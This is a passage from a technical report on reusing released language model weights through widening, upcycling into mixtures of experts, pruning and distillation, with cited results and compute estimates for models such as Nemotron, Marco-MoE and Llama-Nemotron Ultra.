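Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, tested whether it is worth preserving the predictions at all. They widened small language models and trained them to final sizes of up to 1.2 billion parameters, using a simpler method called shrink-zero-perturb:

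W_new = 0.4 × (W_old, padded with zeros) + noise.

Zeros fill the space for the new neurons, but with zeros alone these neurons would receive no gradient and never start learning, so noise is added to activate them. Multiplying the old weights by 0.4 stops them from dominating the new ones. A model enlarged from 32 to 286 million parameters reached a final loss of 2.76 without noise and 2.46 with it.

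A widened model's initial performance is a poor guide to its performance after training. Shrink-zero-perturb damages the model's predictions at the start, but the model soon recovers and overtakes models widened with Net2Net. Shrink-zero-perturb also beat HyperCloning, a newer function-preserving method, although the gap narrowed with training. In a comparison that started from a 77-million-parameter model, its loss was 3.14 early on, against 4.18 for HyperCloning, and 1.67 against 1.69 at the end.

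### How far a model can grow

The growth factor is the size of the new model divided by the size of the base model. Mallik and colleagues fixed the final size and varied the size of the base to find the largest growth factor at which enlarging a model still beats training from scratch. The table shows their estimates at three points in the training of a 287-million-parameter model.

| Compute spent on the larger model (FLOP) | Limit if the base is free | Limit if the base's training counts |
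|---|---|---|
| 1.65 × 10¹⁸ | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| 5.18 × 10¹⁸ | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| 9.90 × 10¹⁸ | 4.6 | 1.0 |

A limit of 1.0 means that no enlargement beats training from scratch. Early in training, even a very small base helps. By the end, the base helps only if it is at least about a fifth of the final size, and the advantage disappears if the lab also has to train the base. The middle column applies to released weights. The estimates are rough. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their data, the final limit in that column averaged 4.2, with a standard deviation of 2.2. With Net2Net, the limit fell to 1.0 even when the lab did not have to train the base.

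Mallik and colleagues recommend doubling as the most reliable choice for a lab that can do only one training run. They also found that the benefit was greatest with up to about 20 training tokens per parameter and shrank with longer training. One explanation is that the old weights make up only a small part of a much larger model, so its starting point is close to random. The old weights may also keep the model near a solution that suited the smaller network.

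These numbers do not transfer directly to the models in use today. The experiments covered width only, and the researchers trained each model on at most 30 tokens per parameter, whereas developers often train released models on hundreds or thousands. A lab starting from scratch would need much longer to catch up with such a base. But Mallik and colleagues cite earlier work in which heavily trained bases gave smaller gains, and a two-stage scaling law for stacked models describes the same pattern. SOLAR and the 11-billion-parameter Bielik models grew by only about half, and LLaMA Pro by about a quarter, well below a doubling.

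### Moving only some of the weights

When a developer changes a model's architecture, most of the old weights no longer fit. Upstage faced this problem in 2026 with Solar Open 2, a mixture-of-experts model with 250 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active for each token. Its predecessor, Solar Open 1, had 102 billion in total. Upstage replaced most of the attention layers with a different type and increased the experts in each layer from 128 to 320.

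According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team copied 5.69 billion weights from the old model, 2.3 per cent of the new total. These included the embeddings, which fitted because the tokenizer had not changed, the parts of the attention layers whose shapes still matched, and the shared expert in each layer, which processes every token. The team gave the other experts random weights because copies of the old experts might have stayed too similar to each other.

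In a test on a slightly smaller model, the run with transferred weights reached a training loss of 1.8 after 12.6 billion tokens, while a run from random weights needed 21.5 billion. The first run was 1.7 times as fast, but it saved only 8.9 billion tokens, which is less than a tenth of one per cent of the about 12 trillion that Upstage later used to train Solar Open 2. The advantage was still growing when the comparison ended, so the eventual saving may have been larger. Even so, Solar Open 2 is much closer to a model trained from scratch than to an enlarged one like SOLAR.

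### Running the same layers several times

A lab can also deepen a model without adding layers by running the existing ones more than once. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UpLoop*, did this with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B Base. They ran the first three and last three layers once, and each layer in between three times in a row before moving on to the next. Looping the whole model would have fed the output of late layers into early ones, creating the same mismatch as at SOLAR's seam.

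The first pass works as in the original model. In the second and third passes, gates, which are learned values between 0 and 1, scale down what the layer adds to each number in the hidden state. The corrections in these later passes ended up only about 14 to 21 per cent as large as those in the first. After fine-tuning on about 13 billion tokens, the model averaged 58.1 on 20 tests, compared with 51.9 for a version without loops and 54.6 for a version with loops but no gates. A fourth pass raised the average only to 58.7.

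UpLoop adds almost no weights, so the model needs about as much memory as before, apart from the working memory for the extra passes. But each token now goes through 96 layer passes instead of 36, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run. Chen and colleagues compared models with the same number of stored layers, not the same compute, so the result does not show that looping is a better use of compute than a larger model. The method also raised the average score of a small mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters from 51.0 to 55.0 on 17 tests.

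## How is a released model turned into a mixture of experts?

Adding experts to a model increases the compute per token much less than adding the same number of weights by making it deeper or wider. *OLMoE* (2024) compares two models trained from scratch, both using 1.3 billion parameters per token. One was a dense model, which uses every weight for every token, and the other was a mixture of experts with 6.9 billion total parameters. The mixture of experts matched the dense model's final performance with about a third of the tokens. It was only about twice as fast in machine time, because the extra weights take up memory and slow down each step.

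A lab that has downloaded a dense model can convert it into a mixture of experts and train it further, which researchers call upcycling.

### The basic conversion

Upcycling changes only the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process tokens separately. Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022) published the original recipe in *Sparse Upcycling*:

1. Copy the feed-forward block several times. Each copy is an expert. Komatsuzaki's team did this in half of the layers, while later teams have often converted all of them.
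2. Add a router with random starting weights. It scores every expert for the current token and picks the k experts with the highest scores, often two.
3. Copy all the other weights unchanged.
4. Continue training on next-token prediction or whatever task the base model was pretrained on.

The layer's output for a token x is a weighted sum over the chosen experts:

y = p₁E₁(x) + … + p_kE_k(x),

where the weights p come from the router's scores. At the start, every expert computes the same thing as the original block, F(x). If the weights sum to one, then y = F(x), and the new model makes the same predictions as the base whichever experts the router picks.

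During training, labs add a penalty for sending too many tokens to the same experts. In one *OLMoE* experiment without this penalty, the router initially sent every token in the first layer to a single expert and later used only two, so the others took up memory without processing any tokens.

The conversion makes the model much larger. In the typical case described in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025), feed-forward blocks hold three quarters of the weights, not counting embeddings. With eight experts and two active per token, a base with 1 billion parameters becomes a model with 6.25 billion, of which 1.75 billion process each token. The lab needs enough memory for all 6.25 billion. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) lists upcycling among the standard features of the company's free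 training software, so the lab does not have to write the conversion code.

### Making the copies diverge

Eight identical experts perform no better than one. The router sends different tokens to different experts, so their updates differ and their weights slowly diverge. But the router starts out random, so at first every expert receives much the same mix of text.

A higher learning rate helps a converted model train. He, Khattar and colleagues (2024), in *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts*, converted a 2-billion-parameter NVIDIA model and compared each expert with the block it came from, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction. At the low learning rate from the end of pretraining, similarity stayed close to 1 and the loss soon stopped improving. Raising the rate to its original peak reduced similarity to between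 0.6 and 0.7 and gave a lower final loss. They saw no severe forgetting, but they were training on data the model had already seen, which an outsider usually cannot do.

Another remedy is to erase part of each copy. *Drop-Upcycling* (Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues, 2025) picks a fraction r of the neurons in each expert at random and replaces all the weights into and out of them with random numbers that have the same mean and spread as the originals. Each expert loses a different set of neurons, so the experts differ from the first step of training but still keep much of what the base model learned. If r is one half, any two experts share about a quarter of the original neurons.

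Nakamura and colleagues typically started from dense models trained on 1 trillion tokens and trained the converted models on 500 billion more. Models whose experts were plain copies began well but improved more slowly than a mixture of experts trained from scratch. When the copies were partially erased, the model improved about as fast as the one trained from scratch and stayed ahead of it throughout. Their largest model, with 5.9 billion active parameters, performed about as well as a dense 13-billion-parameter model from the same family for about a quarter of the training compute. By the 6ND rule and the study's usual token counts, the training after conversion alone takes 23 per cent of the dense model's compute, so the quarter seems to exclude the compute used to train the base model. Excluding it is appropriate for anyone who downloads the base model, but not for a lab that has to train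 its own.

Ethan He and colleagues had tried something similar on their 2-billion-parameter model, resetting half of each expert's weights, and found no improvement. Their runs may have been too short to show one, since they lasted only 110 billion tokens and Nakamura and colleagues report the clearest advantage in runs of hundreds of billions.

Some teams train the copies on different subjects before combining them, but the benefit seems to fade. *Skywork-MoE* (2024) built eight experts from copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model specialised in Chinese, English or code, plus one unspecialised copy. After 90 billion tokens of joint training, the loss was less than 0.01 better than with identical copies. Nakamura and colleagues tested a similar method that used an extra 300 billion tokens to train the specialists, but the combined model still improved too slowly. *SPRI* (2026) decomposes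 the base model's weight matrices and uses different components for different experts, so the differences between experts come from what the base model has learned, not from random numbers.

### Slicing a block into small experts

Many current mixtures of experts use dozens or hundreds of small experts instead of eight large ones, because this gives the router far more combinations to choose from. Eight experts with two active allow 28 possible pairs. Sixteen experts of half the size, with four active, allow 1,820 combinations for the same compute. To build such a model from a dense one, a lab has to cut the feed-forward blocks into slices.

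For some token, a block with four neurons might add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to one of the numbers in the hidden state, for a total of 10. The lab cuts the block into slice A, the first two neurons, which add 3, and slice B, the last two, which add 7. Slices always sum exactly to the whole block because each neuron works independently of the others, as Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) show in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*. The lab then makes two copies of each slice, which gives four half-width experts, A1, B1, A2 and B2. The router picks two of them for each token.

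If the router picked A1 and A2, the layer would count slice A twice and leave out slice B. He and colleagues prevent this by giving the router the same starting weights for A1 and B1, and another shared set for A2 and B2. A1 and B1 then always get equal scores, and so do A2 and B2, so the two highest scores always belong to a complete pair. If the router's weights for the chosen pair sum to one, each expert gets a weight of one half, and the layer adds

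½ × 3 + ½ × 7 = 5.

Multiplying every expert's output weights by two brings this back to 10. The layer now has twice as many feed-forward weights, but it produces the same output and uses the same compute per token, apart from the small router. Further training can then make the copies differ and allow the router to mix slices from different pairs.

The correction is much larger at realistic sizes. NVIDIA's team cut each block into 8 slices and copied each slice 8 times, giving 64 experts with 8 active. Their router divides its weights among all 64 experts before picking 8, so each expert starts with a weight of about 1/64 and the output is about 64 times too small. To correct this, they multiplied the weights going into and out of the neurons by 4. The neurons in their 15-billion-parameter model square their input, so the output grows by 4² × 4 = 64. Without these two fixes, the loss started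 very high and never returned to the base model's level.

Slicing a model into ever smaller experts eventually stops helping. He et al. got the best results with 64 experts, and 256 did slightly worse on the 15-billion-parameter model, perhaps because so many copies are hard to tell apart. *DivMoE* (2026) reports that accuracy can collapse to almost random guessing when all the small experts come from a single dense model. It instead slices several copies that have first been trained further on mathematics, code, science or common sense. With public data, the resulting models beat their dense bases on most of 15 benchmarks, whereas earlier methods had left models worse than their bases. The collapse is not inevitable, since NVIDIA and Alibaba have both built working models from slices of one base.

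### Results from T5 to Marco-MoE

Komatsuzaki and colleagues at Google converted image models and T5, an early family of language models. For the larger T5 sizes, they started from checkpoints that Google had released. The converted models had 32 experts in each converted layer and were trained for about half as long again as the base had been. They beat their dense counterparts by 1.5 to 2 points on SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tests. Upcycling also did better than making the model deeper by repeating layers. A mixture of experts trained from scratch needed about 120 per cent of the dense base's training compute to match the upcycled model.

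NVIDIA's larger experiment used Nemotron-4 15B, the model that Parmar and colleagues had trained further. In it, He and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts versions of the model on 1 trillion tokens and compared them with the dense model trained on the same data.

| Version | Compute per token | Validation loss | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base after 8 trillion tokens | – | 1.623 | 59.3 |
| Dense, 1 trillion more | same as base | 1.377 | 65.3 |
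| 64 small experts, 8 active | same as base | 1.320 | 66.2 |
| 8 full-size experts, 2 active | higher | 1.306 | 67.6 |

The paper's abstract reports that upcycling raised the score from 65.3 to 67.6, but the model that scored 67.6 also used more compute. At equal compute the gain was 0.9 points, compared with 6 points from training the dense model on the new data mixture. Loss improved more clearly, by about 4 per cent. NVIDIA did not train a 15-billion-parameter mixture of experts from scratch, so the table shows that upcycling beats further dense training but not that it beats training from scratch.

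*Marco-MoE* describes a more recent and much longer run. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), at Alibaba's international e-commerce division, started from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from another part of the company. For Marco-Mini, they cut each feed-forward block into 4 slices, copied these to make 256 experts with 8 active, and partly erased them using Drop-Upcycling. The resulting model has 17.3 billion parameters, of which 0.86 billion are used for each token. They then trained it on 5.1 trillion tokens in 29 languages.

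| Base model | Active parameters | Total parameters | English | Multilingual | Regional knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion | 55.9 | 38.8 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 63.3 | 48.3 | 65.6 |
| Marco-Mini | 0.86 billion | 17.3 billion | 63.7 | 50.9 | 65.0 |

Marco-Mini matches a dense model with more than four times as many active parameters, although it needs over four times the memory. But it scores 8 to 11 points below Qwen3-4B on exams in Chinese. The training data included a lot of synthetic text, such as questions and answers that a larger model had translated, so the conversion accounts for only part of Marco-Mini's performance.

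Jiang and colleagues put the training compute for Marco-Mini at 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP, but the 6ND rule gives only 2.6 × 10²² for its 5.1 trillion tokens. The difference, 1.3 × 10²³, matches the rule's estimate for training a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens, the most that Alibaba used for any Qwen3 model. The published total therefore appears to include the base's pretraining. If so, someone who downloaded the base would have needed only about a sixth of that compute. The base's contribution to the final quality is less clear. In a test over 100 billion tokens, the upcycled model learned much faster than one trained from scratch, but the team did not continue the comparison to 5.1 trillion.

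### When a model trained from scratch catches up

Liew and colleagues, at the Japanese company SB Intuitions, measured how the value of upcycling depends on the length of training before and after the conversion. They trained dense models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on varying amounts of English web text, copied the feed-forward blocks without erasing anything, and trained the results further. Some runs lasted a few hundred billion tokens. If D1 is the number of tokens used to train the base and D2 the number used after conversion, then for a given model size the loss follows

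L = A · D1^(−α₁) · D2^(−α₂ + α₃ log D1) + E.

A, E and the α's are positive constants fitted to the runs. The first power of D1 gives a longer-trained base a lower starting loss, but the term α₃ log D1 makes its loss fall more slowly as D2 grows. Liew and colleagues suggest that the weights of a heavily trained base are already close to the best a dense block can do, so further training does little to make the copies differ. Researchers have since found similar laws for continued pretraining and for stacking layers.

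The study also gives a threshold, D*, beyond which training from scratch is more efficient. For a base with n billion parameters, eight experts and two active,

D* ≈ 4 × n^(−0.7 + 0.04 log n) billion tokens.

For a base with 1 billion parameters, n is 1 and the threshold D* is only 4 billion tokens, which would make upcycling almost useless to anyone able to train for much longer. *OLMoE* reports a far higher threshold for a model of the same size, also with eight experts, two of them active. Its developers converted a 1-billion-parameter base trained on 2 trillion tokens, then trained it on 610 billion more. The model trained from scratch caught up with the upcycled one after roughly 500 billion tokens and surpassed it at around 600 billion.

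The gap does not come from how the two studies charge for the base. In both, the dense model's tokens are free, and the comparison counts only the tokens used to train the mixture of experts. Liew and colleagues define D* by

L_scratch(D*) = L_upcycled(D1 = D*, D2 = D*).

The from-scratch model and the converted model each train on D* tokens, but the base also trained on only D* tokens before conversion. For a base with 1 billion parameters, that is 4 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,000 for the base in *OLMoE*. D* therefore applies to converting a model that has barely begun its training, and nobody releases models at that stage.

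The study's published coefficients can be used to calculate the threshold for better-trained bases of the same size. The model trained from scratch catches up after about 12 billion tokens if the base was trained on 20 billion, and after about 50 billion if the base was trained on 100 billion. Liew and colleagues conclude that upcycling becomes less efficient the more the base has been trained, which is true of the rate of improvement. But a lab that downloads the base gets its lower starting loss without doing that training, and in these examples the lower loss means the model trained from scratch takes longer to catch up.

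For a base trained on 2 trillion tokens, far outside the range of the experiments, the formula predicts no crossover, which contradicts the *OLMoE* result. At 500 billion further tokens, the predicted losses differ by less than 0.03, and the formula's typical error on held-out runs was 0.015, so it cannot locate a crossover between curves this close.

The *OLMoE* threshold is 25 per cent of the base's tokens, or somewhat more of its compute, because two experts process each token. This is still well below the 120 per cent that Komatsuzaki and colleagues found. *OLMoE* suggests several reasons for the gap. Komatsuzaki's team used T5, which has a different architecture, and in part of the model they routed tokens by picking the top tokens for each expert, whereas *OLMoE* picked the top experts for each token. The *OLMoE* base had also been trained for a very long time for its size, which may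 have made its weights hard to change. Adding random noise to the copied weights did not help.

Neither threshold is a firm guide for someone converting a current release. The *OLMoE* test used plain copies, whereas partly erasing the copies kept Nakamura and colleagues' models ahead for 500 billion tokens of further training, on a base trained on only 1 trillion. *Sparse Upcycling* (2024), a later paper with the same main title as the Google one, notes that earlier results are hard to apply to released models because the models' learning rates have been lowered and their training data is missing. Marco-Mini's further training used about 14 per cent as many tokens as its base had probably seen, a smaller share than the one at which the *OLMoE* model lost its lead.

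The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which developed *OLMoE*, still trains its mixtures of experts from scratch. Tao and colleagues' main reason is that the converted model in the *OLMoE* test stayed ahead for only about 500 billion tokens, and they plan far longer training runs. They add that if one budget has to cover both stages, training the dense model leaves fewer tokens for the final one. Liew and colleagues likewise found that a lab with no existing base should train its target model directly. A lab that downloads the base avoids this problem, but Tao and colleagues also note that upcycling ties the new model to the old one's design. The base in the *OLMoE* test lacked a normalisation step that makes training more stable, and its starting weights came from a distribution that the developers later found to be worse. A lab could add the normalisation step during the conversion, but it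 cannot change how someone else initialised the base.

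## How are released large models cut down into smaller ones?

Many organisations lack the hardware to run the largest released models. They can make a smaller model by pruning, which means removing layers, neurons, attention heads or experts from a trained model. Pruning makes the model's predictions less accurate, and labs usually repair this by distillation, in which they train the pruned model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of the original (the teacher).

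### Scoring and removing parts

A lab first estimates how much each part of the model contributes. To build NVIDIA's Minitron models, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues ran 1,024 text samples through Nemotron-4 15B and recorded how strongly each neuron, attention head and entry of the hidden state responded (*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, 2024). They deleted the parts with the weakest average response. To score whole layers, they removed one at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Both tests take little compute because the model only has to make predictions.

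Narrowing the layers worked better than removing some of them. After 1.8 billion tokens of retraining, a narrowed model with 7.7 billion parameters had a loss of 2.05, while a shallower one with 9.4 billion had a loss of 2.16. A model of similar size trained from random weights was still at 3.95. Scores taken right after pruning are a poor guide because the ranking of candidate shapes kept changing for the first 300 or so training steps. The team therefore retrained 15 to 18 candidates briefly for each target size before choosing one.

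Muralidharan and colleagues got better results from pruning a model's final checkpoint than from pruning an earlier one. This helps outsiders, because developers normally release the final checkpoint. That checkpoint is a worse base for continued pretraining, however, because the learning rate has been lowered by then.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

At each position in the training text, the teacher gives a probability p(v) to every token v in the vocabulary, and the student gives a probability q(v). The usual distillation loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, averaged over all positions:

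L = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v)).

The loss is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. Suppose the text so far is "She poured a cup of". The teacher gives "tea" 60 per cent and "coffee" 30 per cent, while the student gives "tea" 30 per cent and "coffee" 60 per cent. If their other probabilities are identical, the loss is 0.6 × log 2 − 0.3 × log 2, or about 0.21.

If the next word in the text is "coffee", ordinary training raises the student's probability for "coffee" further, and the student would need many similar sentences to learn that "tea" is more common. Distillation corrects both probabilities at once, along with those of the roughly 128,000 other tokens in a vocabulary like Llama 3's. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which applies the Minitron recipe to Polish, adds that the student learns how confident to be.

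Muralidharan and colleagues tested this by making a 4-billion-parameter model in several ways. The runs in the table all used the same compute, so those with distillation trained on fewer tokens because running the teacher also takes compute.

| Starting point | Training | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Ordinary | 150 billion | 46.2 | 24.4 |
| Pruned from 15B | Ordinary | 150 billion | 50.9 | 24.6 |
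| Pruned from 15B | Distillation | 100 billion | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| Pruned from 15B to 8B, then to 4B | Distillation | 100 billion | 52.0 | 42.5 |

With ordinary training, the pruned model did no better than guessing on MMLU. Nearly all of the gain in common sense (HellaSwag) came from the surviving weights, while the gain in knowledge (MMLU) came from the teacher. A lab that downloads a large model gets both the weights to prune and the teacher. But these runs were short, and a model trained from scratch on trillions of tokens would do far better than the one in the first row.

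Distillation also suits outsiders because it depends less on the original training data. In *Puzzle*, Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) compared several losses on a cut-down Llama 3.1 70B. They used public text because they didn't have Meta's training data. Adding the ordinary next-token loss to their best combination of losses lowered the average score from 84.2 to 83.0. They suspect that the added loss made the model fit the substitute text too closely. *Forgetting in Language Models* found a similar problem with ordinary training on substitute replay data.

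### Sheared LLaMA and Llama 3.1

In *Sheared LLaMA*, an early demonstration on a released model, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) cut Llama 2 7B down to 2.7 and 1.3 billion parameters without distillation. They attached an adjustable switch to each layer, head, neuron and hidden dimension, and trained the switches together with the weights on 0.4 billion tokens until the remaining network had the shape they wanted. They then trained each smaller model on 50 billion tokens of public data.

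The larger of the two pruned models averaged 56.7 on 11 tests, ahead of OpenLLaMA 3B v2, which was trained from scratch on 1 trillion tokens and averaged 55.7. Xia and colleagues estimate that matching OpenLLaMA took about 3 per cent of the compute needed to train from scratch, not counting the compute Meta used to train Llama 2. But the MMLU score fell from 46.6 to 26.4, close to what guessing would produce. The pruned models also kept more of what Llama 2 had learned about code than about general web text, so during training the team added more of the kinds of data on which the models lagged.

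NVIDIA cut Llama 3.1 8B down to two models with 4.5 billion parameters each, one by narrowing the layers and the other by removing 16 of the 32 layers (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*).

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | 65.3 | 81.8 | 48.6 |
| Narrowed | 94 billion | 60.5 | 76.1 | 41.2 |
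| Half the layers | 94 billion | 58.7 | 73.2 | 16.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, not pruned | 2 trillion | 51.3 | 73.0 | 23.9 |

The shallower model runs 2.7 times as fast as the original, compared with 1.8 times for the narrower one, but it lost most of its mathematical ability.

Sreenivas and colleagues report a 150-fold saving in tokens, but the saving in compute is smaller. They found that Llama was a worse teacher on NVIDIA's data than on its own, so they first trained it on about 100 billion tokens of NVIDIA's data. This took 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6ND rule. Training the student took 2.5 × 10²¹ and running the teacher alongside it took another 1.5 × 10²¹, for a total of 8.8 × 10²¹. Training a model of the same size from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 46 times as much. Nobody has trained that model, so it is unclear how much better it would be than the pruned ones.

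Quality fell less when the cut was smaller and the retraining longer. The same team cut Mistral NeMo from 12 billion parameters to 8 billion and retrained it on 380 billion tokens. The smaller model scored 69.5 on MMLU, compared with 69.0 for the original, but scored two points lower on HellaSwag.

### What a family of three sizes costs

Developers often publish a model in several sizes. Muralidharan and colleagues at NVIDIA estimate that, for a family of three models, training only the largest and pruning the others from it takes 1.8 times less compute than training all three from scratch. The table below shows the compute for a similar family, with models of 15.6, 8.3 and 4.2 billion parameters. Training each model from scratch takes 8 trillion tokens, while distilling each pruned model takes 200 billion, a fortieth as many. The table includes the compute for running the 15.6-billion-parameter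 teacher, which NVIDIA's estimate leaves out.

| Model | Three separate runs (10²¹ FLOP) | Pruning by the developer | Pruning by a downloader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.6 billion | 750 | 750 | 0 |
| 8.3 billion | 400 | 16 | 16 |
| 4.2 billion | 200 | 11 | 11 |
| Total | 1,350 | 777 | 27 |

The original developer reduces total training compute by a factor of only 1.7, because most of the compute goes into the largest model. Someone who downloads that model doesn't have to train it, and can make the two smaller ones with about a twentieth of the compute needed to train them from scratch.

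It is less clear whether the cut-down models are as good as those trained from scratch. NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter Minitron scored 63.8 on MMLU after training on 94 billion tokens. The company's earlier Nemotron-3 8B, trained from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens, scored only 54.7, but it also used older data. Llama 3 8B, a closer contemporary trained from scratch on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 65.3.

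### Searching for the best shape

Removing the same share of every layer wastes capacity, because some layers matter much more than others. With NVIDIA's Puzzle method, each layer can be cut by a different amount. Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues gave each of the 80 layers in Llama 3.1 70B six options for its attention part, from full size to complete removal, and nine for its feed-forward part. That makes 54 combinations per layer and about 10¹³⁸ possible models, far too many to test.

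To avoid testing whole models, the team first trained each replacement part separately to imitate the part it would replace, which took about 1 billion tokens. They then put one replacement at a time into the full model and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Adding up these scores estimates the damage from any combination. A standard optimisation program can then find, within seconds, the combination with the least estimated damage that meets limits on memory, speed and response time. Because the replacements had not been trained together, the team finished with 45 billion tokens of distillation. The resulting 51-billion-parameter model kept 98.4 per cent of the original's accuracy and produced 2.17 times as many tokens per second.

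NVIDIA then applied Puzzle to Llama 3.1 405B to produce Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which has 253 billion parameters (*Llama-Nemotron*, 2025). The search removed many attention parts and shrank some of the feed-forward parts, leaving a run of 50 layers with no attention. In *FFN Fusion*, Bercovich, Dabbah and colleagues (2025) merged 49 of these into four wide layers that chips can process in parallel. The merged layers no longer receive each other's output, but each had changed the hidden state so little that this had little effect. The MMLU score fell from 84.2 to 82.8, then rose to 85.2 after distillation.

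On eight H100 chips, the new model generates 71 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 41 for the original. Recovery training used 65 billion tokens of distillation and 88 billion of continued pretraining. Excluding the search, this took about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the compute Meta used to train the 405-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | Ultra, before reasoning training |
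|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.6 | 88.1 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 69.6 | 80.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 86.0 | 88.4 |
| RULER (128,000 tokens of text) | 73.7 | 83.2 |

The gains probably come from the continued pretraining, which used newer data and included very long documents. They show that a lab can make up for a large cut, though the cut itself may still have done harm.

### Removing experts

In a mixture of experts, a lab can remove whole experts and leave the rest of the network alone. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, score expert j by its average contribution to the layer's output:

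S_j = average of g_j(x) · ‖f_j(x)‖,

where g_j(x) is the weight the router gives the expert for token x, and ‖f_j(x)‖ is the size of the expert's output. The average covers only tokens that the router sends to that expert, so a specialist that is rarely active but important can still score highly. The lab deletes the lowest-scoring experts in each layer, and the router chooses from those left.

Merging similar experts usually does more damage than removing some of them. A router may mix two experts 90 to 10 for one token and 10 to 90 for the next, but merging them fixes one blend for every token.

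Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, without retraining either model.

| Model | Short coding tests | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Tool use | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.6 | 54.0 | 69.0 | 75.0 |
| With half the experts | 61.9 | 52.2 | 67.4 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 63.1 | 55.4 | 66.6 | 78.0 |
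| With half the experts | 62.4 | 57.6 | 56.4 | 64.3 |

Coding ability was almost unchanged, but Kimi K2 lost 14 points on multiple-choice questions, and its score for using tools over several turns fell from 35.5 to 16.4. The text used to score experts largely determines which abilities the smaller model keeps. When the researchers used general web text instead of code, coding accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to zero.

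NVIDIA's reduction of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B to 88 billion parameters is a stronger case because it included retraining. In *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*, Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the experts, mostly from later layers, and limited 8 of the 18 attention layers that had covered the whole text to the latest 8,192 tokens. After 84 billion tokens of distillation and some reinforcement learning, the smaller model averaged 58.7 on the highest reasoning setting, slightly above the original's 58.2. It produced up to 2.82 times as many tokens per second on a single H100. Its answers were also 9 per cent longer on the highest setting and 57 per cent longer on the medium one, which offset part of the speed gain.

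### What pruned models lose

The 88-billion-parameter model's average score rose, but its scores on some tests fell. Its score for reasoning over long documents dropped from 46.8 to 40.8, even though the team had used that test to choose which attention layers to limit. Its score on RULER, which also tests long inputs, rose by ten points, but the team had changed how the model encodes position and notes that the same change might have helped the original. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge and reasoning, its score fell from 18.9 to 16.4. Much of the rise in the average came from competition mathematics and instruction following, which reinforcement learning may have improved.

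Pruning can also harm a model's performance in languages other than English. *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) tested pruned models on five tasks from the web-hosting company Hostinger, in up to 35 languages. With half its experts removed and no retraining, Qwen3-30B kept 99 per cent of its score on classifying and extracting information but only 70 per cent on writing. Removing a quarter of the experts cut its pass rate for short website descriptions from 93.5 to 80.5 per cent. Most of the failed non-English descriptions had copied an English phrase from the prompt.

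At least 68 per cent of the text they used to score the experts was English, which may have contributed. The wider evidence is mixed. The same researchers had earlier found that scoring experts on English text weakened a model's Lithuanian, while another group found that English samples worked for seven languages. The first researchers also cite a study in which pruned models could pick the right answer from a list but not write it themselves. This happened for 12 per cent of English questions and 34 to 50 per cent of questions in other languages, so multiple-choice tests can miss much of the damage.

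### One release, many sizes

Publishing a large model also lets others publish smaller ones. Puzzle needs only the weights, and scoring experts takes very little compute. For their largest models, Lasby and colleagues scored experts on about 12,000 samples of at most 16,384 tokens each. For Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, this takes at most about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a three-hundredth of the compute needed to train Llama 3.1 8B on another 100 billion tokens.

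Cutting down a model still requires enough memory to load the full version, and distillation can take a large cluster. NVIDIA used 32 eight-chip machines to distill its Llama and Mistral models. But one lab can do this work and publish the result for everyone else. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on a machine with eight H100s. The version cut down to 253 billion parameters takes up 506 gigabytes, so it fits. At four bits per weight, Kimi K2 takes up about 510 gigabytes, and removing half its experts reduces this to roughly 260, which fits on four H100s.

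The original developer cannot rely on a model's size to limit who runs it, because others can release smaller versions. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, and by February 2026 the public could download an 88-billion-parameter version from NVIDIA and a 60-billion-parameter version from Multiverse Computing.

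## When does training from scratch overtake building on released weights?

A lab that starts from released weights begins with a much better model than one that starts from random weights. But the released weights are already fitted to their original training data, and with enough further training, a model trained from scratch may overtake one built on them. Only a few experiments, mostly with small models, have located this crossover. They suggest that it depends on how much text the lab has in its target subject or language.

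### Pretraining as a multiplier on data

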